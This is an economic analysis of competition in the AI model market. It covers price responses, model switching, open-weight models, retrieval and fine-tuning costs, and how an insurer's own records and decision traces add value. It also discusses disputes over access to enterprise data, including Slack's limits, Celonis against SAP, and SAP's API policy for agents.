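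Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, using open-weight models, where several hosts sell exactly the same model. They compared hosts of one model on one day across 32,539 daily observations, allowing for each host's usual level of business. A host that charged 1% less sold about 1.1% more tokens, whereas in Bertrand's model it would have won all the business. Hosts differ in speed, though, and some take more than five times as long to respond as the quickest host of the same model. OpenRouter's software also picks the host for many requests, partly on price, so some of the measured response doesn't reflect customers' decisions.

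The response to price looks even weaker between models. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, reconstructed weekly OpenRouter sales for 358 model versions between February 2024 and October 2026. At the same measured capability, a 1% higher price went with about 0.7% less use. *State of AI* (2026), OpenRouter's study of 100 trillion tokens, also found a weak overall response.

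These estimates are probably too low. Expensive models may have strengths that benchmarks miss, which would keep their sales up. If the price elasticity were 0.7, a developer could raise its price by 10%, lose about 7% of its volume and earn more revenue with less computing. It is odd that developers haven't done this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate conflicts with profitable pricing.

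A temporary discount gives a different picture, because it changes the price but not the model. According to *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, an August 2026 post by OpenRouter, OpenAI discounted the two cheaper models in its GPT-5.6 family, Terra and Luna. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, while use of the undiscounted top model, Sol, rose 11%. The discounted models' share of all OpenRouter tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%, and competitors' combined share shrank. Some customers may have done work earlier than planned, and growth from such a small base is easy. Still, many buyers on the platform evidently switch models when the price is low enough.

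### Using several models, and moving to new ones

Demirer and colleagues also had records of individual firms' use of models on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. But most of those firms used one model for more than 90% of their work on Azure, which the researchers interpret as a sign that they were experimenting with the others. Azure sold mainly OpenAI models at the time, so a firm using two models there was often using only one developer, and the records would not show if it also used Anthropic directly. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many companies could change developer if they had to.

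New releases are another test. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell almost one for one, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained users at launch without an immediate drop for competitors. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* notes that older models often keep users even on OpenRouter, where switching takes almost no effort. Testing a replacement may be costly, or customers may have built their products around one model's behaviour.

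Demirer and colleagues looked at the 20 days on either side of each launch, but competitors take share from a model over a longer period. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of OpenRouter revenue halves within 12 weeks of its launch period and falls by 96% in the first year. They attribute about four fifths of the loss to newer models from other developers. That estimate depends on choices such as how closely one developer's models are assumed to substitute for each other, and it drops to about two thirds under another definition of a frontier model.

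How quickly one model replaces another also depends on the work. In programming, a frontier model's share of use halves in about nine weeks. In role-play it takes seven months, and in translation the share doesn't decline at all. Zhang and colleagues expect companies with tested, integrated systems to switch more slowly than OpenRouter's customers, and a claims department would have such systems.

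### Prices at constant quality

The price of a given level of model quality has fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues found that a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 became about 1,000 times cheaper in two years. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report a similar fall in the study's 2026 version for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Du (2026) estimates in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020. Du also found that market concentration fell in three years from the equivalent of about two equal-sized sellers to about five.

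Zhang and colleagues calculate that the price of a fixed amount of capability, speed and other features falls by about 71% a year. Almost all of the decline comes from new models that offer more for the money. List prices changed in only 3.5% of the weekly observations, and the prices of models already on sale, weighted by use, rose by about 11% a year. An older model keeps its price and loses its customers, which hurts its developer as much as a price cut would, so changes in list prices reflect little of the competition.

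Prices for the most expensive models have risen. Tunguz, in *There's not enough AI*, notes that Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, twice the price of Opus 5, and that Google's flagship price rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Among cheaper models, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that on July 30 OpenAI cut Luna's price by about 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and Terra's by 20%, but left Sol's price unchanged.

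OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* reports a 20% reduction in the cost of serving the model from engineering work and a separate gain of more than 15% in token-generation efficiency. Those savings alone would not cover an 80% price cut, so OpenAI may have given up some margin on Luna. Peterson reports data from the cloud platform Vercel that show the effect on revenue. OpenAI's token volume there nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but its value at list prices grew by only about 15%, so the average price per token fell by roughly 40%.

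### Open-weight models

In 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter at roughly six times the price of open models. According to MIT Sloan's summary of Nagle and Yue's work, open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release and then quickly closed the gap. Customers paid the premium for the remaining 10% of performance, or for things that performance tests don't measure, such as support and reputation.

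A year later the position had reversed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) puts closed models from the four leading American developers at 23% of OpenRouter traffic in July 2026, although their absolute use was still growing. The two figures cover slightly different sets of companies, but that can't explain a shift this large.

Revenue matters more than token volume for value capture, though. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, 23% of the tokens would bring in about 64% of the spending. The leading developers may have kept most of the revenue on the platform despite losing most of the volume.

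The best open-weight models now trail the best closed ones by some months, and people disagree about whether the gap is growing. In a comment under Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, a co-author of a proposal for a public European AI laboratory argued that Chinese models are falling further behind and that their developers' own test results overstate their performance. The comment cited a May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro by the American standards agency NIST. A lag in months means little to a buyer until someone works out how many more errors it causes on a particular job. Six months may make no difference on routine windscreen claims but matter a great deal on a disputed injury claim.

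### How a leader can still earn

Recent models bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. This suggests that customers will pay for the newest model, so a developer that keeps producing it may keep its margin, but it also means that older models soon earn very little. Some customers probably move to newer models without choosing to, because a developer can change the default model in its own products.

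The newest models can also be much better. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. If a customer had 100 projects for which a freelancer would charge $200 each, the better model would complete about 20 more of them, worth $4,000. Its developer could therefore charge up to $40 more per attempt, less the cost of sorting good results from bad. This gap in scores is the strongest evidence against treating frontier models as interchangeable.

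A model's lead on freelance projects is much weaker evidence of an advantage on ordinary insurance claims. If both models settle 97% of windscreen claims correctly, the leader has almost no advantage on that work. How much more the leader can charge depends on how much better it does the customer's own work.

Computing is also scarce, and a rival with no spare capacity can't undercut anyone. But even during the shortage, the quality-gap rule suggests that scarcity helps a developer less than it seems to. If computing costs rise from $0.50 to $0.80 a claim for both developers, the leader's maximum price rises from $0.70 to $1, but it still keeps only $0.20 because the other $0.80 goes to its computing suppliers. It earns more only if its computing costs less than its rival's. A leader with a long contract at $0.50, facing a rival that pays $0.80, could charge $1 and keep $0.50.

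Staying ahead can be profitable if a developer can spread the cost over enough work. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. At $0.20 a task, a developer would need 2.5 billion tasks like the insurer's to recover $500 million before its lead disappears. So far, market growth has helped make up for lost share. OpenRouter's revenue grows about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, so a model that is still on sale earns about as much as it did at the start, despite losing nearly all of its share. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the largest developers, and at their growth rates the model's revenue would have fallen by 67–78%. If growth slows, losing share will directly reduce developers' income.

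Some of a developer's advantage carries over from one model to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this carried-over capability loses about 40–50% of its value a year, compared with 96% for a single model. The developer therefore has to keep spending to hold its lead. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has risen about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

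### A market in two tiers

According to Narayanan and Kapur's summary, Nathan Lambert expects the market to divide. Customers at the frontier of knowledge work would pay large premiums for products built on the leading developers' best models, and everyone else would make do with open models. He also expects the leading developers to let sales of plain model access decline to protect products with higher margins.

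The price data fit the first part of this forecast, with flagship prices rising while OpenAI cuts Luna's price by 80%. Differences between kinds of work fit it too. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025 programmers used the most capable models on average and translators the least capable. Customers paid $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation, $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. The low legal figure suggests that the seriousness of a subject is a poor guide to the tier of model used. The second part is harder to support because usage charges still bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, though some of that comes from its own products.

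An insurer could well use both tiers, with an open model for most of its claims and a frontier model for the difficult ones. The leading developer would then keep its margin on a small part of the work.

### Running the test

A buyer or an application company can measure the quality gap between models. It runs a sample of settled claims, whose correct outcomes are known, through the current model, the nearest rival and a good open-weight model, and counts how often a person has to redo the work. To have a good chance of telling a 6% error rate from an 8% one, it needs about 2,500 claims per model, or fewer if every model gets the same claims. If each correction costs $10, the results might look like this.

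| Model | Model bill per finished claim | Claims needing correction | Correction cost per claim | Total per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current leader | $1.00 | 6% | $0.60 | $1.60 |
| Nearest rival | $0.50 | 8% | $0.80 | $1.30 |
| Open-weight model | $0.10 | 20% | $2.00 | $2.10 |

The leader's total is $0.30 higher than its nearest rival's, so the most it can charge is again $0.70. The open-weight model has by far the lowest price, but it doesn't limit what the leader can charge because its mistakes cost too much. If better instructions brought its error rate down to 10%, its total would be $1.10 and the leader would have to cut its price to $0.50.

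Model cost should be measured per finished claim, including failed attempts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) reports that choosing among hosts of one open-weight model, Qwen3-32B, cut the cost of about 1.5 million requests by 37.8% compared with the official price. But that comparison leaves out retries, failures, incomplete answers and output in the wrong format, and it can't establish that the hosts' answers were equally good. A host with a lower token price can cost more per finished claim if it fails often.

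It also helps to run each model twice, first with the instructions written for the current model and then with instructions adapted to the new one. Instructions tuned to one model often work less well on another, so the first run alone will favour the current model. The difference between the runs and the hours spent adapting the instructions show what switching would involve.

Those hours are part of the cost of switching. According to *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026), switching is worthwhile only when the gain in price or quality exceeds the cost of checking and migration plus the loss of the cache, which is the discount a provider gives on text it has recently processed. Losing that discount matters most to a program that switches models repeatedly. If adapting and checking the claims application costs $50,000, an insurer that saves $0.30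 per claim on a million claims a year recovers the cost in two months. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year would need 20 months, and Zhang and colleagues found that developers typically stop serving a model after 16. The smaller insurer should wait until its current model is about to be withdrawn and test rival models then, since it will have to test a replacement anyway.

An investor who can't run the test can ask an application company when it last moved a substantial share of its work to another developer's models, how long that took, and what happened to its error rate and prices afterwards. An actual switch is better evidence of how easily models can be replaced than software that merely allows one.

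Every model in the test should have the same claims manual, policy wording and customer history. Otherwise, a model with the insurer's records will usually beat one without them, and the result will measure the value of the records instead of the model.

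## Measuring what an organisation's own information adds

The insurer can use the same test to measure what its records add, by keeping one model and changing which records the model can read. The result depends partly on how the records reach the model. Some of the four common methods of supplying them make it much harder to change models later.

### Retrieval

Retrieval means finding the relevant pieces of an organisation's information and giving them to the model. For example, a claims handler might ask whether a policy covers a kitchen that flooded while the owner was abroad for six weeks.

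1. Beforehand, the software splits the insurer's documents into passages of a few hundred words. A bad split can separate an exclusion from the heading that names the policies it applies to, so many systems attach the heading to every passage.
2. It indexes the passages in two ways. A keyword index lists which words occur where. An embedding model, a small model built for the purpose, also turns each passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
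3. When the question arrives, the software checks which documents this handler has permission to open and leaves out the rest. Checking after the model has answered would be too late.
4. It searches both indexes. The keyword search finds the policy number, and the embedding search finds a clause about "unoccupied" homes even though the handler wrote "abroad".
5. A ranking model, which is slower but more accurate, compares the question with each of perhaps 50 candidate passages and keeps the best ten.
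6. The software inserts those ten passages into the prompt along with the question. At 500 tokens each, they add 5,000 tokens.
7. The model writes an answer and cites the passages it used, so the handler can check them.

The embedding search usually compares two lists by multiplying them number by number and adding up the results. If each list had only two numbers and the question's list were (0.8, 0.6), a passage about unoccupied homes at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96, and a passage about windscreens at (−0.6, 0.8) would score 0.

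Search errors limit how accurate any model can be. If the search finds the right passage for 90% of questions, and the model answers 95% of those correctly and none of the rest, the system is right 85.5% of the time. A perfect model would raise that to 90%, while improving the search to 97% with the same model would raise it to about 92%.

### Long prompts, live calls and fine-tuning

The software can also skip the search and put every document into the prompt. This helps with questions about a whole document, such as whether any two clauses contradict each other, because a search for individual passages may miss one of the clauses. But it costs far more. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's list price for Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table assumes answers of 500 tokens.

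| 1,000 questions | 500,000 tokens of documents in each prompt | 5,000 retrieved tokens in each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 500 million | 5 million |
| Input cost | $4,000 | $40 |
| Output cost | $20 | $20 |
| Total | $4,020 | $60 |

If the discount on recently processed text were 90%, the input for the long prompts would cost about $400, still ten times as much as retrieval. Building the retrieval index and keeping it up to date also costs money, so a small firm with 1,000 questions a year might sensibly pay the $4,000 for long prompts. The insurer couldn't, because a single long prompt per claim would cost $4, more than the $3 it pays for the whole application. Its past claims wouldn't fit in a prompt either, since one year of claims at 2,000 tokens each comes to 2 billion tokens.

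Live calls suit facts that change quickly. An index built last night doesn't show that a customer's policy lapsed this morning, but an agent can use a connector to look up the policy in the claims database when it needs the answer, if the database vendor allows it.

Fine-tuning puts the information into the model. The insurer supplies thousands of past examples, and further training adjusts the model to imitate them. This can teach the model how the insurer words its letters or classifies damage. It works badly for facts that change, because a new policy excess would require another round of training. It also can't restrict a fact to certain handlers.

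These methods affect competition differently. With retrieval, the records stay outside the model, so the insurer can use the same passages with a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer. At an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, re-indexing 2 billion tokens for a new embedding model would cost $200. A fine-tuned model usually runs only on the service of the developer that trained it, unless its weights are open. The insurer can keep its examples and repeat the training elsewhere, but it has to pay for the training and test the new model.

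Retrieval therefore weakens the model developer's hold on the customer, but it may strengthen the application company's, because the application company usually does the work of getting the ranking, permission checks and instructions right. A model developer can regain some of that hold if its product stores the insurer's records or builds up a memory of the insurer's work.

### The two-by-two test

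The insurer measures what its records add by running a sample of settled claims through an older and a newer model, each with and without those records. Suppose these are the savings per claim.

| | Without the insurer's records | With the insurer's records | What the records add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | $3 | $8 | $5 |
| Newer model | $4 | $10 | $6 |
| What the newer model adds | $1 | $2 | |

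The newer model and the records together add $7 to the original $3. Alone, the records would add $5 and the newer model $1. The two are complements because the insurer gains $1 more from having both than the $6 they would add separately.

This makes it awkward to divide the $7, because whichever improvement comes second gets credit for the extra dollar. The usual solution is to average each improvement's contribution over both orders.

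| Order | Credit to the records | Credit to the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Records first, then newer model | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| Newer model first, then records | $6.00 | $1.00 |
| Average | $5.50 | $1.50 |

Economists call this average the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953. On a million claims, the Shapley value of the records is $5.5m a year and that of the newer model is $1.5m.

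These amounts measure how much value each part adds, which can be very different from what its owner is paid. The insurer already owns its records, so it can keep the whole $5.50 unless another company controls access to them. The developer of the newer model could charge up to $2 more per claim than the older model costs, but a rival model worth only $0.20 less per claim would cut that premium to $0.20. Developers also have a reason to build connectors, because the table shows that their newer model is worth twice as much to an insurer whose records it can read.

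In the test, the model should see only documents that existed before each claim was settled, or the search may find the decision itself. "Without records" also needs a careful definition. If a claims manual that any application company could write raises the newer model's saving from $4 to $6, then this insurer's own information adds $4, and the application company can reuse the manual, which adds the other $2, for other customers. Another run, using passages chosen by an experienced handler, shows how much the search could improve. Removing one source at a time, such as the policy wordings or the photographs, shows which ones matter.

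The test should also include a small open-weight model fine-tuned on the insurer's own claims. If it saved $9 a claim and cost $0.10 to run, the insurer would gain $8.90 before paying for the rest of the application. The newer frontier model saves $10 and costs $1, for a gain of $9. The insurer would stay with the frontier model, but its developer could raise the price by no more than ten cents a claim.

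### What published tests have measured

Public tests of AI on workplace tasks mostly compare models that are given the same files. The test closest to a real company's work comes from Epoch AI, which tests models on its own jobs. In October 2026, its researchers gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about the same context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

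*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on judgement or on picking up patterns from examples. In one task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer drew a simple one. If a company buys a retrieval system and sees little improvement, its model may likewise be failing to use the information it has.

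In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports on Epoch's November round, which included newer models. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's general index of capabilities. So the choice of model still mattered a great deal when the context was the same, and the gap didn't show up in the general index. Models also struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own output to better human work.

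Such scores don't translate directly into money. Hong and colleagues point out that a person would have had to reject or revise all of those 65% results, so a rise from 65% to 82% might save little. Savings can rise sharply once the work is good enough to use. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from its October tasks because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An insurer should therefore measure the handlers' time saved and the cost of wrong payments.

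Two broader benchmarks also show that models struggle to use large sets of files. On APEX-Agents, which sets long tasks from a few well-paid professions, the best model of early 2026 got 24% right at the first attempt, according to BusinessGhana's *Are AI agents ready for the workplace*, though those models are now old. On AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 knowledge-work tasks, Claude Fable 5 led but fully solved only 3%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that depended on combining several sources. Cost per task ranged from about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash to over $31 for Fable 5.

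None of these tests ran the models without the files, so they measure only how models differ when all of them have context. They can't show what share of the value comes from context, whether $5.50 of every $7 or some other amount. Repeating the tests without files wouldn't help much, because a model can't answer a question about a file's contents without the file. The useful comparison is between a model's results with the files a company already supplies and its results when the company adds more, and each company has to make that comparison on its own work.

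### Whether better models make context more valuable

In the insurer's grid, the records add $5 with the older model and $6 with the newer one, but the amount could fall or rise with a later model. If the next model saved $7 without the records and $11 with them, the records would add $4. If it saved $4.50 without them and $12 with them, they would add $7.50.

There are reasons to expect the gain from an organisation's own information to rise as models improve. The AA-Briefcase errors suggest that today's models leave much of the available information unused, so a model that combined sources better would get more out of the same files. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the newer model is better at using context to fill gaps, though OpenAI is describing a product it sells.

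How well an organisation's information keeps its value as models improve probably depends on the kind of information. No model can work out from general knowledge whether a customer paid last month's premium, so records of that kind should keep their value. Written instructions are more likely to lose value, because a newer model may not need the step-by-step guidance that an insurer spent months writing and an older model relied on. A good model might also find from old invoices that a particular garage's first estimate is always too high, which would make the invoices more valuable and the claims handler's private knowledge less valuable.

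Better models also do little to solve one problem. In *The System of Record's Front Door*, Jamin Ball (2025), an investor at Altimeter Capital, attributes the real failures of automated work to agents that fetch the wrong definition or fetch it from the wrong system. If the insurer's claims database and its accounts disagree about what a claim cost, a better model may notice, but someone at the insurer has to decide which figure to use.

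### Records of why decisions were made

The claims database may show that the insurer paid $4,000 for storm damage without an inspection, but not who waived the inspection or why. In a December 2025 essay, Gupta and Garg of Foundation Capital argue that records of such reasons will be the basis of the next very large software companies. They call each record a decision trace, and they use the term context graph for a searchable collection of traces linked to customers, policies and earlier cases.

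The main example is an agent that handles a software renewal. The company's rules cap discounts at 10% unless the customer has had service problems. The agent finds three serious outages, an open complaint in which the customer threatens to cancel, and an earlier renewal in which a vice-president approved a similar exception. It proposes a 20% discount and sends the proposal to the finance department, which approves it. The customer database then records only "20% discount". If the agent's software also keeps the reasons, the next agent can use the case as a precedent.

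Gupta and Garg doubt that established vendors can collect these records. A system such as Salesforce stores the current state of an account, so it can't reproduce what people knew when they made a decision. Data warehouses, which copy information from many systems for analysis, receive it after the decision. A start-up whose agent does the work is present when the decision is made and sees every system involved. Foundation Capital's follow-up, *Context graphs, one month in*, adds that models become commodities while decision records grow more valuable as they accumulate.

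Gupta and Garg were replying to Ball's main post on the subject, *Long Live Systems of Record* (2025), published ten days earlier. Ball argues that agents increase the need for one agreed source of truth. Sales, finance and accounting departments often give different figures for the same company's recurring revenue. People can settle this in a conversation, but an agent needs an explicit rule for which figure to use. Ball also doubts that an agent deserves the valuation of a system of record if it sits on someone else's data and the customer can easily unplug it.

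The two sides then debated in a podcast, which Foundation Capital's *Why context graphs are the missing layer for AI* transcribes. Ball worried that context graphs could fail the way semantic layers did. A semantic layer is a shared set of definitions on top of a company's data, and many companies never finished one because their staff disagreed about the definitions. Garg conceded the risk and added that even agreed definitions go out of date. The reply was that a context graph doesn't have to be built in workshops, because it forms as a by-product of useful work. That answers the objection about effort, but an agent that collects two managers' conflicting reasons still has to choose between them.

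Ball nevertheless expects most established vendors to lose profit to start-ups, and compares them to Amadeus, the reservation system that travel agents used before the internet. Amadeus survived and is worth about $30 billion, but Ball values the online travel agencies that took over the customer relationship at hundreds of billions.

The research firm Forrester objects on different grounds in *We’ve Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years*. It argues that decision records already exist but are scattered across tools, which favours vendors that already have a map of a company's systems, teams and customers. Atlassian, for instance, extracts reasons from the records in Jira, its software for tracking work. Forrester also expects the records to go stale unless people keep checking them, as regularly happens with companies' inventories of their own computer systems. Many of the most valuable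 decisions happen in phone calls and corridors, where no agent is present.

Forrester's point about stale records seems the most serious for the insurer. Suppose managers waive inspections for two weeks after a big storm, and nobody records that the exception has ended. An agent that treats those cases as precedents could keep waiving inspections for months, and each waiver would add another precedent.

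The protection the records give also depends on how fast a rival could rebuild them. If 5% of the insurer's claims involve an exception, an application company collects about 4,000 decision records a month. If the first 10,000 provide most of the benefit, a competitor could collect that many in two and a half months. Records of rare events, such as a once-in-a-decade flood, would take years to collect.

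Gupta and Garg give no figure for what decision records save, and Foundation Capital has a financial interest in the answer because it backs start-ups that collect these records. The insurer can measure the saving by running the newer model with its ordinary documents, then again with the decision records added. If the saving rises from $9.50 to $10, the records are worth $0.5m a year, which is the most the insurer should pay for them.

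### Teece's theory of scarce complements

David Teece's 1986 paper on who profits from innovation offers a way to judge which of these assets will earn money. A revised version, *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, also uses EMI's CT scanner as its leading example, but focuses on the training, support and servicing that hospitals wanted with it. Established medical equipment companies such as General Electric could supply these, but EMI could not.

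According to the theory, who profits from an innovation depends first on how easily others can match it, and then on who owns the complements that customers need in order to use it. If patents or secrecy keep imitators out, the innovator has time to buy in the complements it lacks. If imitation is easy, who profits depends largely on the complements. Ordinary ones, such as delivery vans, are available from many suppliers and give nobody an advantage. A specialised complement, which few companies have and a rival can't build quickly, lets its owner claim much of the profit, even if it invented nothing.

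On the numbers so far, the insurer's records look like a scarce complement. A rival developer's model comes within $0.20 a claim, so the model is fairly easy to imitate, but no one else has this insurer's claims history. Any model also needs those records to settle the insurer's claims, while the insurer can use them with whichever model it chooses.

The insurer's shareholders may not keep this money, because other insurers have their own records and could make similar savings. If they all save $7 a claim and compete on price, much of the saving will go to policyholders as lower premiums. An insurer keeps the gain for longer if its records are better than its competitors', for example because it has covered flood-prone houses for thirty years.

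Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply the same theory to AI but conclude that different companies hold the scarce complements. They agree that patents and secrecy won't keep new model developers out for long. But they list six assets that a developer needs: computing power, the ability to serve models to users, safety procedures, benchmarks, large amounts of private training data, and the improvement a model gets from its users' activity. Large technology companies control most of these assets, so they expect a few of these companies to dominate model development and confine newcomers to applications, much as Apple and Google do with smartphone apps.

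The evidence since then is mixed. The OECD's count of 47 language model developers and the large share of OpenRouter traffic that now goes to open-weight models suggest that entry is easier than they expected, but the shortage of computing supports their emphasis on it. They were also asking who can compete in building models, which is a narrower question than who profits from using them, and their list doesn't include customers' own records.

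The two lists of scarce assets overlap at the last item on theirs. If a developer is allowed to learn from the insurer's claims, the insurer's corrections can improve a model that its competitors also use, which makes its records less scarce.

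## Finding out who controls access to the information and who learns from it

Owning records does not by itself let an organisation profit from using them with AI. The insurer owns its claims files, but they sit in another company's database, and that vendor decides which outside programs can connect and on what terms. The insurer's staff also correct the AI's drafts, and any company allowed to reuse those corrections can build a better product. A buyer therefore has to check who may let an AI system read the data and act on it, and who may use what they learn from that work to improve their products.

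### Slack's limits on messages

Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns, gave an early example of how quickly a company can narrow access to the information it holds. On May 29, 2025, it limited some outside applications to one request a minute for message histories, with at most 15 items per request (Slack, 2025). The limit covered new applications outside Slack's marketplace and new installations of existing ones. At that rate, an application can read up to 21,600 messages a day and would need about 15 months to copy an archive of 10 million.

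Slack also restricted what applications may do with the messages they read. According to National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025), the new terms ban bulk exports, lasting copies and indexes, and any use of the data in large language models. CDO Magazine reported that the search company Glean could no longer keep a long-term index of Slack messages. Dust, which sells AI assistants that work inside Slack, told customers that the terms for marketplace applications also rule out bulk indexing and enterprise search.

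Salesforce said it was protecting customers' data. Copies of private messages in other companies' systems are a risk, but Salesforce also sells AI that uses those messages. In October, Slack (2025) announced a limited release of a search interface for outside applications. An application that relies on it can retrieve messages when it needs them, but the quality of the results depends on Slack's search, so a rival can't win customers by building a better index.

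### Celonis against SAP

The longest-running dispute involves SAP, whose software runs accounting, purchasing and other operations at many large companies. Celonis sells process mining, which uses the records in such systems to show how work actually moves through a company. SAP owns a competing product, Signavio. In March 2025 Celonis sued SAP in San Francisco, alleging that SAP used its dominance to restrict companies' access to their own data.

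That June, SAP agreed not to interfere with Celonis's data extractor or charge customers extra for using it until the case ends, according to Process Excellence Network's *SAP won't interfere with Celonis data extractor in antitrust litigation case*. In October, the judge dismissed some claims but let the antitrust, unfair competition and false advertising claims continue (Scarcella, 2025, *Software giant SAP must face rival's antitrust lawsuit, US judge rules*). *Cracks in the Data Door*, by the lawyers Albertson, Ensign and Ostrau, highlights one surviving claim, that SAP monopolised a separate market for access to the data in its systems. If Celonis wins on that claim, a vendor could break the law by restricting access to data even if its customers chose its software freely.

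*Celonis V. SAP Update* (Fulmer, 2026) summarises the amended complaint that Celonis proposed in May 2026. Celonis alleges that SAP's terms confirm that customers own their data, but that SAP used a series of technical notes to restrict how they could extract it. It says two methods remained, one that SAP no longer supported and another whose fees sometimes exceeded the price of the outside tool. The customers' contracts had not changed, so a buyer who read only the contract would have missed the restrictions. Celonis also alleges that SAP bundled Signavio free or nearly free. SAP denies the allegations. As of May, the trial was due to start on December 7, 2026. In June the judge allowed Celonis to add trade-secret claims, according to *Celonis can add trade-secret claims to antitrust suit against SAP* (Wilts, 2026).

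SAP fared better in Germany, where the competition authority closed a preliminary inquiry on July 30, 2026. *SAP sees German watchdog drop probe into data-access terms* (Crofts, 2026) reports that the authority found no evidence of unlawful restrictions but would keep monitoring the market. A complaint from Celonis had prompted the inquiry, according to *SAP secures closure of abuse of dominance investigation by German FCO* (Jones Day, 2026), an account by SAP's own lawyers. The German outcome is compatible with the American ruling, because the American judge had decided only that the allegations were detailed enough to proceed.

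Litigation is slow. Celonis will have waited 21 months for a trial, and a smaller application company without a similar interim agreement could have lost most of its customers by then.

### SAP's rules for AI agents

On April 27, 2026, SAP published a policy on its APIs, the interfaces through which other programs use its software. The policy allows AI systems that choose and carry out their own series of API calls to connect only by routes that SAP endorses (SAP, 2026). It restricts large-scale copying in the same way. Customers may not get around these controls with intermediary services, custom code or impersonation.

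ASUG (2026), a group for SAP customers, confirms that enforcement began on June 9 with a security patch that blocks one interface companies had used to copy data into other vendors' systems. In slides presented on May 30, SAP (2026) offered customers an opt-out that lasts until December 31.

SAP says that agents send far more requests than its interfaces can handle and create security risks. Its chief executive, Christian Klein, says in ERP Today's *SAP API Policy Raises New Questions About ERP Integration and AI Access* that SAP has to slow down interfaces that receive millions of calls. These are fair reasons for rate limits and identity checks, but weaker reasons for requiring outside agents to use a gateway that SAP runs and can charge for.

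Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) focuses on that charge. SAP made its agent-building tools and agent-to-agent connections free until the end of 2026 but had not published prices for 2027. Forrester describes SAP's own Joule agents as the only way in for outside agents. In later slides, SAP describes a less restrictive arrangement in which customers can use any outside AI platform through open protocols and a second gateway, but SAP would control both routes.

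The slides also state that existing integrations should keep working if they use documented interfaces as intended. Forrester found no such promise in the policy itself, and no figure for what counts as large-scale copying. The German-speaking user group DSAG objects in *New SAP API Policy* that the contractual status of these documents is unclear. A customer negotiating a renewal should ask SAP to put the price ceiling, the volume limit and the treatment of existing connections in the contract, because SAP can revise its documentation and slides without the customer's agreement.

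### Why vendors have started to charge

Other vendors have similar plans. The chief executive of HubSpot, which sells customer databases to smaller companies, suggested "toll gates" for agents, according to The Information's *Agent Toll Gates* (2026). Bratton, in *ServiceNow Is Putting Up a New Tollgate for AI Agents*, reports that agents will have to pass through a new layer called Action Fabric to reach data in ServiceNow's software, and that ServiceNow will measure how often customers use it. On an earnings call covered by CIO (2026), Salesforce executives presented Headless 360, which lets agents use Salesforce without its screens, as a new source of income. According to Salesforce Ben, Salesforce denied changing its access policy in a dispute with the data-copying company Fivetran, but acknowledged an earlier price change for connectors, the software links between programs.

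PYMNTS's *ServiceNow, SAP and Workday Make AI Agents Pay to Play* connects the charges to per-seat pricing, which agents are eroding. Suppose the insurer pays its database vendor $2m a year for 400 handlers at $5,000 each. If the AI application lets the insurer manage with 300, the vendor loses $0.5m, or $0.50 a claim. The first $0.50 per claim of any access fee would then replace lost revenue, and only the rest would be newly captured value.

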